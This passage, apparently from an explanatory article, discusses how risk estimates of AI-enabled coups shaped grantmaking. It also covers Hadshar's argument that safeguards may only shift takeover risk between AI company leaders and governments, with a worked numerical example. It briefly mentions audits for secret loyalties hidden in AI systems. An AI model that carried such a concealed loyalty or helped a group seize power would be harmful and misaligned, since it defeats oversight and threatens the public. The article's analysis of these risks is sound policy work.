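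The effect of political events is harder to assess. Longview wants researchers to monitor government pressure on AI companies, design limits on what those companies supply to governments, and study the surveillance of judges and protesters. These priorities seem to reflect concerns about current politics as well as future AI. But Longview doesn't cite any particular event as its reason, and it excludes proposals that are partisan or meant to influence elections.

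The two earliest funders can't have been reacting to the current US administration, which took office in January 2025. The Survival and Flourishing Fund did have a political reason for separating its tracks. It thought that freedom and fairness had each become associated with one side of politics, so grantmaking by bipartisan consensus could neglect both.

So there is little sign that the probability estimates themselves had much effect on funding or advice. The arguments behind them seem to have had more influence. *AI-enabled coups*, which gave no overall probability, had a traceable influence because 80,000 Hours based its first page on that report. Treating human takeover as a separate danger also made it possible to give it its own budget or survey question.

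### When a safeguard shifts the risk to someone else

Finer divisions might be more useful for choosing between safeguards. In an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in December 2025, Hadshar warned that some measures to prevent power from becoming concentrated may only be "shifting probability mass around", making one group less likely to take power and another more likely.

Her first example was an audit for secret loyalties in AI systems, which would make it harder for a company's leaders to stage a coup. But the audit would also remove a loyalty that a well-meaning company might have hidden so that it could switch the system off if the government used it to seize power. Government oversight of AI companies could likewise make a government power grab easier, because it strengthens officials. Even software that helps citizens organize could help plotters do so.

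Suppose that, out of a hundred futures, chief executives of AI companies seize power in six and government leaders in another six. A law that puts AI companies under close government supervision reduces power grabs by chief executives to two but raises those by government leaders to nine, so the total falls only from 12 to 11. An evaluator who counted only chief executives, as the AI Futures Project did in its 2% to 20% range, would conclude that the law had prevented two thirds of power grabs.

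Davidson's 10% can't show which group a safeguard should target first, because he never divided it between companies and the executive branch.

Hadshar doesn't think there is a good answer to whether companies or governments deserve more trust. Some people would rather have Google as dictator of the world because they expect it to be more competent. Others would choose the US government because it represents voters and has stronger checks on it. She compares the problem to writing the US Constitution, whose framers kept having to ask what would restrain each new check.

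She prefers measures that help many groups at once. For example, Congress, the courts and investigative journalists could get access to AI as good as the president's, and companies and governments could disclose what their systems can do and which deals they have made with each other. She and the philosopher Will MacAskill are also wary of merging all AI development into one international project. They prefer a shared governing body that hires several competing developers, similar to the international satellite organization Intelsat.
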